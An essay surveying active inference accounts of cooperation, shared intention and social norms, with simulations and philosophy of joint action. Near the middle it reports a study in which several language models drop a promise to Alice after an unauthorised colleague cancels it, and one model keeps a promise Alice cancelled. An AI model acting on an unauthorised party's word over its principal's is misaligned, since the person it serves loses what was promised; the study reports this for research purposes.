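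In two of the four models, the weak agent has a theory of mind, which here means it can draw conclusions from its partner's behaviour. It sees its partner's distance and movement, and it knows which targets the partner wants. If the partner settles, it is probably at one of those targets, so the weak agent can work out its own position. In two of the models, the agents have "goal alignment", meaning that both give up their private targets. The researchers ran each model 180 times, three times from each starting cell.

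| Model | Weak agent has theory of mind | Agents give up private targets | Weak agent's performance | Performance of the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No | No | Slow and inaccurate | Baseline |
| 2 | Yes | No | Faster than in model 1 | No apparent improvement |
| 3 | No | Yes | Worse than in model 2 | Clearly better than in models 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Clearly improved | Best |

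In model 2, the weak agent used what it learned from its partner to get what it already wanted. It still ended up at its private target about as often as at the shared one. The model has no process by which theory of mind could change the agent's goals, so we can't conclude from the study whether understanding leads to shared goals in general. The study does show that an agent can understand another without sharing its goals.

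The improvement from model 2 to model 4 is also less surprising than it looks, because of how Kaufmann and colleagues measure group performance. They imagine many copies of the pair as one large system and treat the agents' positions as that system's belief. They treat the shared target, the food source, as the system's goal, so its free energy is low when the agents gather where it "expects" them to go. Removing the private targets therefore improves the score almost by definition.

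The researchers write that alignment emerges from the agents' own dynamics and does not have to be imposed. In these simulations, however, they set the alignment to its maximum and, as they acknowledge, assigned the shared goals from outside. They leave it to future work to show that such goals could emerge over time, and they present the results as exploratory.

### Is the group itself an agent?

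Kaufmann and colleagues start from the idea that active inference applies at every scale, so agents that minimise free energy can form a larger agent that does so too. Some recent engineering papers make the same claim for networks of machines. *From Passive Mirrors to Active Agents* (2026) describes a network of digital twins, software counterparts of physical devices, as "itself a cognitive agent", provided that each twin updates its beliefs much faster than the twins coordinate and that the network as a whole has a steady state. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) also sets conditions, including that agents affect each other only through their Markov blankets.

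*A Variational Approach to Scripts* discusses a more demanding condition, that all members have the same generative model, including the same preferences. If they do, the group's free energy reaches its minimum at the same point as each member's. This condition assumes much of the agreement that a theory of cooperation would have to explain. Even identical preferences may not be enough in practice, as the two foragers showed when both went for the same apple.

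### A group that samples from a known distribution

For one kind of group, Heins, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Spin glass systems as collective active inference*, worked out the relationship between members and group exactly. Each agent displays one of two states, up or down, and sees what its neighbours display. It assumes that a single hidden state, also up or down, lies behind all of their displays. If Δ is the number of neighbours showing "up" minus the number showing "down", the agent's belief that the hidden state is "up" is

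P(up) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(ζ + γΔ)))

where γ is the precision it assigns to its neighbours and ζ is its prior leaning. For example, with no prior leaning, a precision of 0.5, three neighbours up and one down, the belief is 0.88. The agent then displays "up" with a probability of 0.88.

Physicists use the same rule to simulate magnets, in which each atom tends to point the same way as its neighbours. They already know how such a system behaves in the long run. If σᵢ is +1 when agent i displays "up" and −1 when it displays "down", the probability of any overall arrangement is

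P(σ) ∝ exp(γ × Σ σᵢσⱼ + ζ × Σ σᵢ)

The first sum runs over all pairs of neighbours, so when γ is positive, arrangements in which neighbours agree are the most common. If an experimenter fixes some agents' displays, the other agents sample theirs from the correct probability distribution given the fixed ones. The group performs a form of Bayesian inference this way, although no member represents the distribution.

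This result is exact, but it depends on three conditions. First, agents must update one at a time. Two agents with a precision of 1 and no prior leaning agree 88% of the time if they take turns, but only 50% of the time if they always update simultaneously, because each then copies what the other has just abandoned. Second, any two agents must assign the same precision to each other, which real partners often do not do. Third, the agents must use this particular model of their neighbours. The equivalence would fail if, for instance, each agent assumed a separate hidden state behind every neighbour's display.

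Heins, Klein and colleagues point out that their result conflicts with the view that systems consist of active inference agents at every level. Their group makes inferences but does not choose actions, so it is at most a passive observer. It also infers only the arrangement of its own members. With no prior leaning, "all up" and "all down" are equally likely, and neither gives any information about the world outside the group.

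### Estimating a group's model from outside

In *As One and Many* (Waade, Olesen and colleagues, 2025), a group repeatedly chooses among three slot machines, one of which pays out 80% of the time and the others 20%. One agent tells between 4 and 100 active inference agents the outcome of each choice, and they vote on the next one. Another agent then plays one machine, picking each with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

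The researchers then treated the whole group like a single person in a psychology experiment. They used only the group's observations and choices to estimate its action precision, which measures how consistently an agent picks the option it considers best. They compared this estimate with the members' true action precisions.

When all members were identical, the group had the same action precision as they did. When members varied, the group's precision rose with their average, but less than proportionally. Replacing the lottery with majority rule made the group far more consistent than its members, especially when it was large. For example, if 100 members independently pick the best machine half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time, the best machine gets the most votes in over 99% of rounds.

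The group's estimated precision fell sharply when members had different preferences, because their votes cancelled out. Members who know what they want but disagree can together look like one indecisive agent, so anyone who relied on the group-level model would mistake their conflict of interest for noise.

The method assumes that a group-level agent exists. The researchers drew the group's boundary by hand, chose the type of model in advance and estimated a single parameter. As Waade and colleagues acknowledge, different models can produce the same behaviour, and the method can't tell such models apart.

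A group may also look as if it is making inferences when its members are not. Golden shiners, small fish that prefer the dark, swim more slowly in dim water. In a standard model of their behaviour, no fish can tell which direction is darker, but fish on the darker side slow down and the school swings towards them. *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (Heins, 2026) calculates what a Bayesian observer could infer about the darker direction from the simulated fishes' speeds. At the centre of the school, the estimate had an average cosine of 0.97 to the true direction (about 14° off) for 64 fish, but only 0.54 (about 57° off) for 256 fish.

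The estimates for smaller patches of the school became overconfident as schools grew. With 128 fish, their squared error was about three times what their stated uncertainty implied. Larger schools were still better at staying in dark areas, even though the inferred direction predicted their movements less well. Heins says a direct test would have to identify physical properties of the school that change as its supposed beliefs should. Until someone finds such properties, the beliefs remain an outside observer's useful description of the school.

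### Whom does an orderly group serve?

Even a group that minimises its free energy may serve its members badly. Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues (2026), in *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics*, prove that, under certain conditions, stationary points of a group's free energy correspond to approximate Nash equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour, but all of them might do better if they changed together. The group's total expected free energy can also rise when each member minimises its own, as it did in a three-player game of Chicken simulated by Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2024) in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*.

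Order can also benefit one member at the expense of the rest. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes a simulated flock of 100 agents that act to maximise one agent's "empowerment", which is roughly its ability to influence what happens to it. The chosen agent moves against the flock, while the others align with each other and give up their freedom of direction. Someone who saw only the aligned agents could easily think they were cooperating for mutual benefit.

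An orderly group may even be following one member's mistake. In *Emergence and Collapse of Leader–Follower Flocks through Phantom Targets*, Shinohara, Morita and colleagues (2026) simulated three agents that use a different Bayesian method to predict each other's positions. Each agent moves towards the midpoint of where it expects the other two to be. Occasionally, an agent almost stops updating its belief about one partner and keeps extrapolating that partner's earlier course to a place where nobody is. It then heads for this phantom in a nearly straight line, and the others follow it.

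The 100 runs produced 1,603 flocks. Most had a clear leader, which was nearly always an agent that had stopped updating in this way. In one example, the phantom was 69 units ahead of the leader while the real partner was following behind. The followers did not share the leader's false belief, but they helped sustain the flock by staying close, which weakened the pull on the leader to turn around. When Shinohara and colleagues made the followers stop, the leader typically turned back after 21 steps instead of 60.

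## Can shared expectations about the future amount to shared goals?

The simulated fish in the previous section stay together because each expects to be near its neighbours. Albarracin and colleagues base a theory of group goals on similar expectations. They propose that people who pursue a goal together share protentions, which are implicit anticipations of what is about to happen, and that a shared generative model can represent these protentions. The theory suits agents that already want compatible things, but it doesn't explain how agents with different aims would come to share one. Philosophers who study joint action also give good reasons to think that acting together takes more than expecting the same future.

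### Hearing a melody

The theory starts from the philosopher Edmund Husserl's account of how people experience time, which he often illustrated with a melody. Only one note sounds at any moment, and Husserl called the experience of it the primal impression. But the listener still holds on to the notes that have just passed (retention) and anticipates the next one (protention). Without both, the listener would hear only a series of separate sounds. Neither is a deliberate act, unlike remembering last year's concert or imagining how a song might end. People often notice a protention only when a wrong note contradicts it, much as the simulated songbird's prediction error surged when its song broke off.

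Albarracin and colleagues match Husserl's terms to the parts of a generative model. The last column applies their scheme to the melody.

| Part of the model | Husserl's counterpart | Hearing a melody |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observations | Raw sensory data | The sound that reaches the ear |
| Hidden states | What the person perceives | The tune |
| A and B, likelihood and transitions | "Sedimented" knowledge from past experience | Knowing how such tunes sound and continue |
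| C, prior preferences | Fulfilment or frustration | Wanting the tune to end on the home note |
| D, initial beliefs | Prior beliefs | What the listener expects before the first note |
| E, habits | The horizon of possible experience | A tendency to hum along |

Albarracin and colleagues distinguish protention from the explicit predictions that an agent computes from moment to moment. They associate its content with the model's parameters, which contain what the agent has learned to take for granted. People with similar experiences can therefore have similar protentions without ever discussing them. In a group, members also come to anticipate what the others are likely to think and do.

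The parameters include both B, which represents what the agent thinks will happen, and C, which represents what it wants to happen, and agents can share B without sharing C. Two football fans watching a penalty may both expect a goal, though one hopes for it and the other dreads it. If sharing protentions also means sharing C, the fans don't share them, but the definition then assumes a common preference whose origin still has to be explained. Albarracin and colleagues claim that shared protentional content is necessary for shared intentionality, the capacity to share mental states such as intentions and goals in order to coordinate, but not that it is sufficient.

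### What each agent can do and sense

The mathematics comes from category theory, which studies how parts combine into wholes. Albarracin and colleagues first describe each agent's boundary with a polynomial functor. It is written like a polynomial in school algebra, but each term stands for an action the agent can take, and its exponent stands for the set of things the agent might then sense.

A sentinel, for example, can open or shut its eyes. With its eyes open, it sees either a fox or no fox, which gives the term y². With its eyes shut, it sees only darkness, which gives y. Its boundary is therefore y² + y, and it has to predict which of three combinations will occur: open and fox, open and no fox, or shut and dark. The polynomial is more flexible than an ordinary Markov blanket, which assumes that the same sensations are possible whatever the agent does.

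To describe two sentinels side by side, we pair each action of the first with each action of the second and multiply the exponents. This gives y⁴ + 2y² + y, with nine combinations in all.

A larger construction, the hom polynomial, describes patterns of interaction. Each sentinel can use it to predict what everyone will do and how the world would respond to any joint action. If both sentinels look, the world has four possible responses, because each may or may not see a fox. It has two if only one looks and one if neither does. Either sentinel may be the one that looks, so there are 4 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 16 patterns of response. Each sentinel has a belief over these patterns combined with the four possible joint actions, which makes 64 possibilities. With three sentinels there are 32,768, so a working version would need shortcuts.

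Each agent now has a model of the whole group, but the models may contradict each other. The first sentinel may be sure that the second will keep watch, even though the second plans to sleep. Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the formalism makes the agents' beliefs compatible and that the agents need not share protentions.

### Gluing models together

They add sheaves to represent agreement. A sheaf assigns data to overlapping regions so that pieces of data that agree wherever they overlap can be combined, or "glued", into exactly one whole.

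Suppose robot 1 has a model of a hall and a corridor, and robot 2 has a model of the same corridor and a kitchen. Each predicts which areas will be clear at noon.

| | Hall | Corridor | Kitchen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot 1 | Clear | Blocked | No model |
| Robot 2 | No model | Blocked | Clear |
| Glued model | Clear | Blocked | Clear |

The two robots agree about the corridor, so their models can be combined into one that covers more than either model does alone. If robot 3 replaces robot 2 and expects the corridor to be clear, its forecast contradicts the other robot's, and no single model can contain both.

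In larger groups, agreement between every pair isn't always enough. Three robots might each watch two of three doors, and all think each door is open half the time. The first believes the hall and kitchen doors are always in the same state, and the second believes this of the kitchen and garden doors. The third believes the hall and garden doors are always in opposite states. Any two robots agree about the one door they both watch, but their three models can't all be true of the same building.

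According to Albarracin and colleagues, agents whose models glue inhabit a shared universe and, "with appropriate generative models", share protentions. The qualification matters because gluing tests only what the models have in common. *6G Reasoning Agent Societies* (2026), which applies sheaves to communication networks, gives an example in which one agent holds the scores 80 and 57 and its neighbour holds 44, 80 and 57. They count as agreeing because the first agent has no model of whatever the 44 measures. Gluing would likewise not detect a goal that only one agent represents. The maps of the two foragers would have glued perfectly, even though both foragers walked to the same apple.

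Agents can adjust models that don't glue. *6G Reasoning Agent Societies* describes a method called relaxation, in which each agent gradually moves its beliefs towards those of its neighbours until they match on everything they share. If robot 1 thinks the corridor has a 90% chance of being blocked and robot 3 thinks 30%, both end up at 60%. Like DeGroot's averaging, relaxation produces agreement whether or not it brings the robots closer to the truth. A designer could include preferences in the overlap, so that conflicting aims showed up as a failure to glue. Relaxation would then remove the conflict by changing the agents' preferences, which the people who deployed them might not want.

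Albarracin and colleagues did not simulate any of this. They leave demonstrating consensus-building to future work and say that their proposal does not yet provide a specific testable model.

### The red button or the blue one

*Interactive Inference* (Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo, 2022) describes a simulation in which two agents start at opposite ends of a maze with 21 locations and succeed if they end up at the same button, red or blue. Each can take a short route of three moves through the central corridor or a long route of five moves around the edge. On the short route, an agent's first two moves are the same for both buttons. On the long route, it heads towards one side from the start, so its partner can see early which button it is aiming for.

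Each agent has a belief about which of four joint goals the pair is pursuing: both agents at the red button, both at the blue button, or one at each in either arrangement. It observes where its partner is and assumes that the partner moves efficiently, so it infers that a partner near the red button is probably aiming for red. After every move, it updates its belief and plans again.

In the first simulation, neither agent knew the goal, and each considered "both red" and "both blue" equally likely. They often failed in the first few trials. Once they happened to settle on a colour, they stuck with it, and across 100 runs their performance became nearly perfect within 15 trials. When Maisto and colleagues prevented the agents from inferring goals from positions, performance dropped sharply and the agents kept switching colours, even though they still learned after each trial whether they had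 succeeded.

The researchers occasionally made one agent suddenly certain of the other colour. The pair then usually needed one or a few trials to realign. Agents followed each other easily when they were unsure, but when both held firm but different expectations, each pursued its own and the pair failed.

In the second simulation, one agent, the leader, knew that only red would count. In early trials it usually took the long route, making two extra moves to show the follower where it was going. As the follower became more certain, the leader signalled less, and from about the tenth trial it was most likely to take the short route. In a similar maze experiment, human leaders also took the short route mainly when the follower had little doubt left.

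In the simulations by Maisto and colleagues, the leader knows its own button but is unsure which one the follower will press, and its model represents both as parts of one joint goal. Reducing the follower's uncertainty therefore reduces uncertainty in the leader's own model, which lowers expected free energy. This gives the leader a reason to signal without an added reward for being informative. When the researchers removed the uncertainty term from the calculation, leaders signalled less and pairs took longer to succeed.

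The simulations show how agents can reach a common expectation by watching each other, and how that expectation can guide them both. But the agents start with the goal of matching, and only have to work out which colour to match on. Signalling takes extra effort, but it is in the leader's own interest because the leader can't win unless the follower joins it. A leader that gained when the follower went to the wrong button would have reason to take a misleading route. The researchers leave competitive and mixed situations to future work.

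Pitliya (who also worked on the paper about shared protentions) and colleagues criticise *Interactive Inference* for assuming that agents have identical goals. They add that its model relies on the partner's location to reveal the shared goal, whereas in many tasks actions don't reveal goals so readily.

### Walking together and walking side by side

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* recounts an example from the philosopher John Searle in which people in a park run to a shelter when it starts to rain. On another day, the same people make the same movements as part of a dance performance. Only the dancers are acting together, although the people escaping the rain may predict each other well enough to avoid colliding. Searle explains the difference by a "we-intention", an attitude of the form "we are doing this" that he thinks cannot be reduced to ordinary intentions.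 Each we-intention exists in one person's mind, so someone could have one while hallucinating a partner.

In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) tries to explain acting together without positing a special attitude. He imagines two friends walking down Fifth Avenue beside a stranger. All three keep the same pace, know what the others are doing and choose their best response to it, but only the friends are walking together. The stranger may even be looking for a way to thwart one of them while expecting not to find one.

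Another of Pitliya and colleagues' simulations resembles the walk with the stranger. Two agents in opposite corners of a 3×3 grid had to swap places. Both took the shortest path, collided in the centre and got stuck. When one agent had a model of the other, it correctly predicted its partner's movements and walked around the centre to avoid the collision. Its only goal, however, was to reach its own target corner.

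Language-model agents can also coordinate without any sign of a common aim. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents that did not know they had partners read their partners' intermediate results from a store that the researchers had said was for their own convenience. The pairs succeeded only by using this store, but the study does not show that they intended to coordinate.

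For Bratman, the stranger lacks an intention because believing something will happen differs from intending it. Someone who intends to do something has to find the means, rule out options that would prevent it, and not reconsider without good reason, whereas someone who believes they will offend a guest at a party doesn't have to work out how to do it.

Expectations in active inference can be of either kind. Those in B are forecasts. Those in C lead the agent to look for ways to fulfil them, as intentions do, but they don't commit it to a plan. Maisto and colleagues' agents, for example, re-evaluate their plans after every move.

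Bratman proposes seven conditions that together are sufficient for a shared intention. The agents in the maze meet some of them.

| Bratman's condition | Agents in the maze |
| --- | --- |
| Each intends that they do it together | Roughly: each prefers an outcome that requires both |
| Each intends that the other take part through the other's own intention | No: their preferences cover only where both end up |
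| Each intends that their detailed plans fit together | In effect: plans that lead to different buttons score worst |
| Each is disposed to help the other if necessary | The leader takes a longer route to inform the follower |
| Each keeps the intention only as long as the other does | Partly: followers adapt, but a leader keeps its goal |
| Each responds to the other in ways that serve the joint activity | Yes |
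| All of this is common knowledge | Largely assumed: they have similar models and see each other's moves |

The second condition excludes what Bratman calls the mafia sense of "we are going for a walk", in which one person drags the other along. The third excludes tricking a friend into taking the train to New York when the friend means to drive. These conditions are useful for designing AI agents because an agent that met them would treat its partner's choices as part of its aim, instead of just steering the partner to the right place. The partners can still have different reasons for acting, like the two people in Bratman's *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* who share an intention to travel to Boston.

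Weaker definitions count too much as shared activity. Philosophers Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller suggested that each person must intend to do their part and believe that the conditions for success hold, and that the group must mutually believe that they hold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency*, Gold and Sugden objected that every Nash equilibrium would then count as a shared activity. This includes mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither defected. Two players who each correctly expect the other to defect have a shared expectation, but neither is working towards a joint benefit.

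*Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on legal liability, uses Bratman's earlier work to argue that today's AI agents create only a "functional illusion" of shared activity with their users, because they do not form we-intentions or have normative commitments. Bratman's own approach suggests a less sweeping conclusion, because he identifies intentions by their role in planning and allows that different mechanisms could fill that role.

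### Can a prediction replace a promise?

Bratman's first condition is puzzling because a person who intends that two people have dinner together seems to be deciding for both. Bratman answers that someone can intend a joint activity if they can reliably predict that the other person will take part, just as someone can plan an afternoon at the beach when the forecast is good.

In *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity*, Roth (2014) objects that people who are still deciding what to do can't simply take a forecaster's view of what they will do. Relying on a prediction would undermine the decision it was meant to support. He proposes that partners sometimes have the authority to settle a matter for each other, so that one can act directly on the other's intention. Active inference requires the forecaster's view, since the agents in the maze infer their own plans and their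 partner's in the same calculation.

Making each intention conditional on the other doesn't solve the problem either. Roth points out that if two people each intend to go for a walk as long as the other does, both can satisfy their intentions by staying at home. The songbirds that learned to be silent ended up in a similar position, because each bird's silence confirmed its partner's model.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks that acting together also requires a joint commitment. If Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack speeds ahead, Sue is entitled to rebuke him, and he isn't free to quit without her agreement. The psychologist Michael Tomasello holds that human collaboration requires both a joint goal and a joint commitment. Bratman agrees that partners usually have obligations to each other, but he thinks these come from ordinary morality, for example because one partner has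 led the other to rely on them. He imagines two people who sing a duet after telling each other "no obligations". If one stops, the other may be surprised but has no right to complain.

Critics also think Gilbert is too strict in holding that no one can leave a joint commitment unilaterally. If people create a joint commitment by expressing their readiness to each other, that exchange may itself be a shared activity, which would make her account circular.

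I find Bratman's duet convincing as evidence that people can act together without obligations.

Commitments matter more when one partner would gain by leaving. A prediction that Jack will stay changes once he has a reason to go, whereas a commitment still gives him a reason to stay and gives Sue grounds for complaint if he leaves.

A commitment also specifies who is owed the action and who may cancel it, which a forecast does not. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether six language models keep track of this. In a simulated team chat, an assistant promised Alice that it would do something once a condition was met, such as booking a room once the agenda was final. Sometimes Alice then cancelled the request, and sometimes a colleague with no authority to cancel it told the assistant not to bother. After the colleague's message, everyone in the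 chat might expect no booking, but the assistant still owes Alice one.

Without instructions about who may cancel, two of the more capable models, Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol, dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs after a colleague directly cancelled it, compared with 31% and 17% when nobody had cancelled. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B made the opposite mistake and carried out the promise in 69% of runs after Alice herself had cancelled it.

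Wei and colleagues then had models keep a ledger of their outstanding commitments. This stopped four of five models from carrying out cancelled promises. One model, gpt-6-luna, needed both the ledger and a paragraph explaining who may release a promise. Its accuracy was 49% with the paragraph alone and 83% with both.

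## How do shared expectations become social norms?

People queue, stop at red lights and clear up after their dogs even among strangers to whom they have promised nothing. Active inference researchers explain such behaviour as a feedback loop. People change their surroundings as they act, and newcomers learn from those changes what to expect, then reinforce them by acting on their expectations. This explains well how a group comes to do the same thing, but less well why anyone thinks that people ought to do it.

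### A path across the park

A few people cut across a park lawn to save time and leave a faint track. Others follow the track and wear it into a dirt path. Constant, Ramstead and colleagues (2018) point out in *A variational approach to niche construction* that the walkers need not intend this or even notice it, because each only wants to get across the park. Niche construction is the biologists' term for the changes that organisms make to their surroundings, such as beaver dams.

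Constant and colleagues describe the surroundings as "learning" about the organisms. A lawn has no beliefs, but it "learns" in the sense that its condition comes to reflect how people walk on it. The same equations can describe the walker or the lawn with only the labels changed, because the walker's actions are the lawn's input and the lawn's appearance is the walker's input.

*Regimes of Expectations* (2019), a second paper by Constant, Ramstead and colleagues, describes this learning as updating counts. Suppose a strip of lawn starts with a count of 9 for "looks like grass" and 1 for "looks like a path", so a passer-by has a 10% chance of seeing a path there. If each crossing adds one to the second count, the chance is 55% after 10 crossings and 90% after 80. The first crossing raises it by about 8 percentage points and the 81st by only 0.1. As more people use the path, each person can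 alter it less, and newcomers can learn from it more reliably.

Walkers can see a path at a glance, but a lawn takes months to change. The 2018 paper argues that slowly changing surroundings can therefore preserve what quick learners have found out, even across generations. For example, young bearded capuchin monkeys in Brazil learn to crack palm nuts partly by watching adults. The adults also leave hammer stones, bits of shell and oily residue at the cracking sites. These traces last for years and draw the young monkeys to the right places to practise.

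Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018), in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, simulated an agent seeking the most efficient route to a fixed location. In some runs, the agent's movements altered the environment without the agent knowing. An adaptable agent learns its way around a rigid environment, while a rigid agent reshapes an environment that changes easily. When both can change, they settle into an arrangement that depends on how readily each does so. Because the simulation has only one agent, it models a habit rather than a custom, which requires several agents.

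Albarracin and Pitliya go further and describe the worn path as engraving a group's shared beliefs in its surroundings, where later generations find them. That seems too strong. Some walkers may have taken the route because they were late for work and others to avoid the geese, and newcomers who follow the path can't learn those reasons from it.

### What one does here

*Regimes of Expectations* tries to get from such traces to obligation. Constant and colleagues call a cue "deontic" (from the Greek for duty) if it indicates what one does in a given situation, and their main example is a red traffic light. A plan gets deontic value directly from the cue, in addition to the value it has because the agent expects it to bring information or preferred outcomes:

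ln P(π | o) = ln P(o | π) + ln P(π) + constant

P(π) is the agent's usual ranking of its plans by expected free energy, and P(o | π) is how strongly it associates the cue o with the plan π. Suppose a walker who wants to keep her shoes clean is 60% inclined to go round the lawn and 40% inclined to cross it. She has also learned that a worn track is nine times as likely where people cross as where they go round. Seeing a track then makes her 86% inclined to cross, without her having to think about mud, time or other people's motives.

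Skipping this reasoning saves effort and also makes the behaviour insensitive to circumstances. Constant and colleagues hold that deontic value does not depend on what the agent wants or how uncertain it is, which could explain why some people wait at a red light on an empty street at 4 am. *Representation Wars* compares this to a reflex. The light triggers a stop, which gives the driver a chance to check their phone.

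"What one does" can mean two things. At one point, Constant and colleagues define it as "the most likely action that a typical agent (like me) would perform", which is a forecast. Elsewhere, they describe people asking themselves, "what would mother want me to do?", which is about approval. The two can differ, because a mother may know that most children run across the flower beds and still not want her child to do it.

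The traffic light example doesn't show this difference, because drivers usually stop at red and are also supposed to. It is also an odd case of what the loop produces, since a city installs the light and fines people who ignore it. The difference is clearer in a park where people have worn a path past a "Keep off the grass" sign. The path shows what people do and the sign shows what somebody thinks they ought to do, but the equation has the same term for both.

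Constant and colleagues acknowledge that their model "remains purely theoretical", and they support it mainly by reinterpreting existing experiments. Some of these fit the model well. In one, people followed the majority only when they were unsure of their own ability and enough others had made the same choice, as we would expect if they treated other people's choices as evidence.

The Ultimatum Game fits this account less well. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. People often reject very unequal offers, whereas chimpanzees accept them. Constant and colleagues suggest that people have learned to rely on third parties who support cooperation. But someone who had merely expected a better offer could take the money and expect less next time. People who instead give up money to punish the proposer seem to think the offer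 was wrong.

### Learning a culture from other minds

Veissière, Constant and colleagues (2019), in *Thinking through other minds*, extend the account from single cues to whole cultures. They argue that people learn norms by taking part in practices that direct their attention, which lets them infer what others expect about the world and about how to behave. A child who walks through the park with her parents every day learns where they look, what they step around and when they pull her back. Veissière and colleagues also make the bold claim that other people's expectations are the main source of the regularities that humans use to predict and organise behaviour.

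The article appeared with more than two dozen commentaries. In one of the most critical, *Maladaptive social norms, cultural progress, and the free-energy principle* (Colombo, 2020), the philosopher Matteo Colombo objects that the theory equates the adaptive value of an outcome with its probability. If they were the same, following a social norm would always be adaptive, but many norms are obviously harmful. He also accuses Veissière and colleagues of blurring the difference between descriptive expectations, which are beliefs about what enough people do in a situation, and normative ones.

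Defenders have a fair answer to the first objection. In active inference, the relevant probability is the one an agent's own model assigns to an outcome, and an agent can firmly expect to do something bad for it. *Regimes of Expectations* itself says that people look to what a typical person would do even when this is maladaptive or irrational.

This answer has a weakness, however, because papers in this tradition often treat frequent states as healthy ones. The 2018 paper on niche construction, for example, notes that a fish is most likely to be found in water. Being common is a sign of health in this case because fish that leave the water die. But a custom can be common for centuries without being good for the people who follow it, so its frequency and predictability are no evidence that it benefits them.

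Clément and Dukes (2020) suggest that emotions provide another route to culture, one that teaches more about what should be than about what is. A parent's look of horror at a trampled flower bed teaches a child that walking there is wrong, which a track through the flowers can't. In their reply, *TTOM in action* (2020), Veissière and colleagues accept that the commentaries suggest useful refinements, and say they are working on adding feelings and individual differences to the theory. Adding feelings would help because a feeling can mark an action as bad even when the action is common.

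### Being predictable to others

The psychologists Jordan Theriault, Liane Young and Lisa Feldman Barrett offer a different explanation in *The sense of should* (2021). They want to explain why people feel obliged to meet others' expectations even when nobody will reward or punish them. They start from the premises that the brain makes predictions, that prediction errors use energy, and that people act in advance to avoid using that energy.

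People are easier to predict when nothing surprises them. Someone who walks against the flow on a crowded path makes others swerve, and then has to react to their swerving. If she does what they expect, they stay predictable and she saves herself effort. In this account, people can feel pressure to follow an arbitrary custom without any threat of punishment, because they benefit from keeping their own surroundings orderly.

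This improves on the worn path in one respect, because the walker now has a reason to care what others expect of her, beyond using their behaviour as a guide. But these expectations are still only predictions. Suppose a man is always late and his friends count on it. If he arrives on time, they are surprised and may be unprepared, but they don't think he has done anything wrong. If he is late again, they are annoyed even though they predicted it. Any theory that derives obligation from predictability has to explain why these two cases differ.

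### Conventions and norms

Philosophers distinguished the relevant kinds of expectation long before active inference. David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) analyses customs such as driving on one side of the road. Roughly, a regularity is a convention if everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as the others do, even though a different regularity would have worked as well. All of this must also be common knowledge, but nobody needs to believe that the regularity is right in itself.

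In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow a social norm when they believe both that enough others follow it and that enough others think they ought to follow it and may punish them if they don't. She calls the second belief a normative expectation. It matters most when people would rather do something else.

| Habit | Why people do it | Do they believe others think they ought to? |
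| --- | --- | --- |
| Taking the shortcut | It is quicker, whatever others do | No |
| Keeping left on a busy path | It avoids collisions, as long as others keep left too | Not necessarily |
| Clearing up after one's dog | Others do it and would disapprove of anyone who didn't | Yes |

The loop of traces and expectations explains the shortcut well, and also how walkers settle on keeping left, since each is better off doing what the others do. These are cases of coordination. Clearing up after a dog is a case of cooperation, because each owner would save trouble by leaving the mess. Correctly expecting everyone else to clear up gives an owner no reason to do the same, and might even tempt them to leave one mess behind.

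Bicchieri holds that a norm can also exist when hardly anyone follows it. The dog owners in a filthy park may all believe that people should clean up after their dogs, and be ready to do so if the others did. A newcomer who learned only from the state of the grass would conclude there was no such rule.

Some evidence favours the active inference account, however. In experiments that Bicchieri and Erte Xiao published in 2009, participants divided money with someone who had no say in the split. When earlier participants' behaviour conflicted with their views about what one should do, people's choices followed the behaviour. Beliefs about what people do can therefore outweigh beliefs about what they approve of, even where fairness norms apply.

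Active inference can represent normative expectations too. A model could include other people's approval as a hidden state and give the agent a preference for it. Constant and colleagues come close to this when they discuss the classic distinction between conforming to learn from others and conforming to win their approval. They treat the second as a matter of the agent's preferences. So a model agent can follow a norm that puts it at a disadvantage, but only if its preferences include approval.

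### Dissent and reform

If people learn to do what everyone does, it is hard to explain how customs change. In *Small steps for mankind*, Kastel, Hesp and colleagues (2023) simulated how a dissenting idea spreads. They reject models in which ideas spread like viruses, because people reinterpret what they hear. When two agents in their simulation talk, they influence each other and their models of the world converge, much as the songbirds' states did.

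Kastel and colleagues started 49 of the 50 agents close to a common view, the status quo, but varied how firmly each held it, from strict conservatives through centrists to sceptics. The last agent, the "rogue", held a strongly opposed idea and was completely resistant to the consensus. Agents talked in pairs, and every conversation slightly altered their models. They could choose whom to talk to, so they had to balance confirming what they already believed against exploring what others thought.

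The population split into groups, each of which maintained its beliefs through selective conversations that reduced its members' uncertainty. Similar clusters formed in the simulated social network, where agents also chose their sources. Small changes to the precisions in the agents' models could change the kind of split.

The simulation shows how disagreement can spread and last among agents that only try to reduce uncertainty. It does not explain where dissent comes from, because the researchers added the rogue agent themselves and made it immune to persuasion. They also deliberately gave the new idea no content, so that it could stand for mere rejection of the status quo. Neither idea could therefore be better than the other, although they call their subject cumulative culture, a term commonly used for the build-up of beneficial knowledge. The agents have beliefs about an idea, but no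 rule that anyone ought to accept it.

In *Have we lost the thinker in other minds?*, Bouizegarene (2020) objects that some people are willing and able to question social norms, even though this takes more effort than following them. The theory can partly explain this through curiosity, which may lead someone to depart from a norm to find out whether there is a better one. But curiosity doesn't explain why reformers often object to customs they already understand very well.

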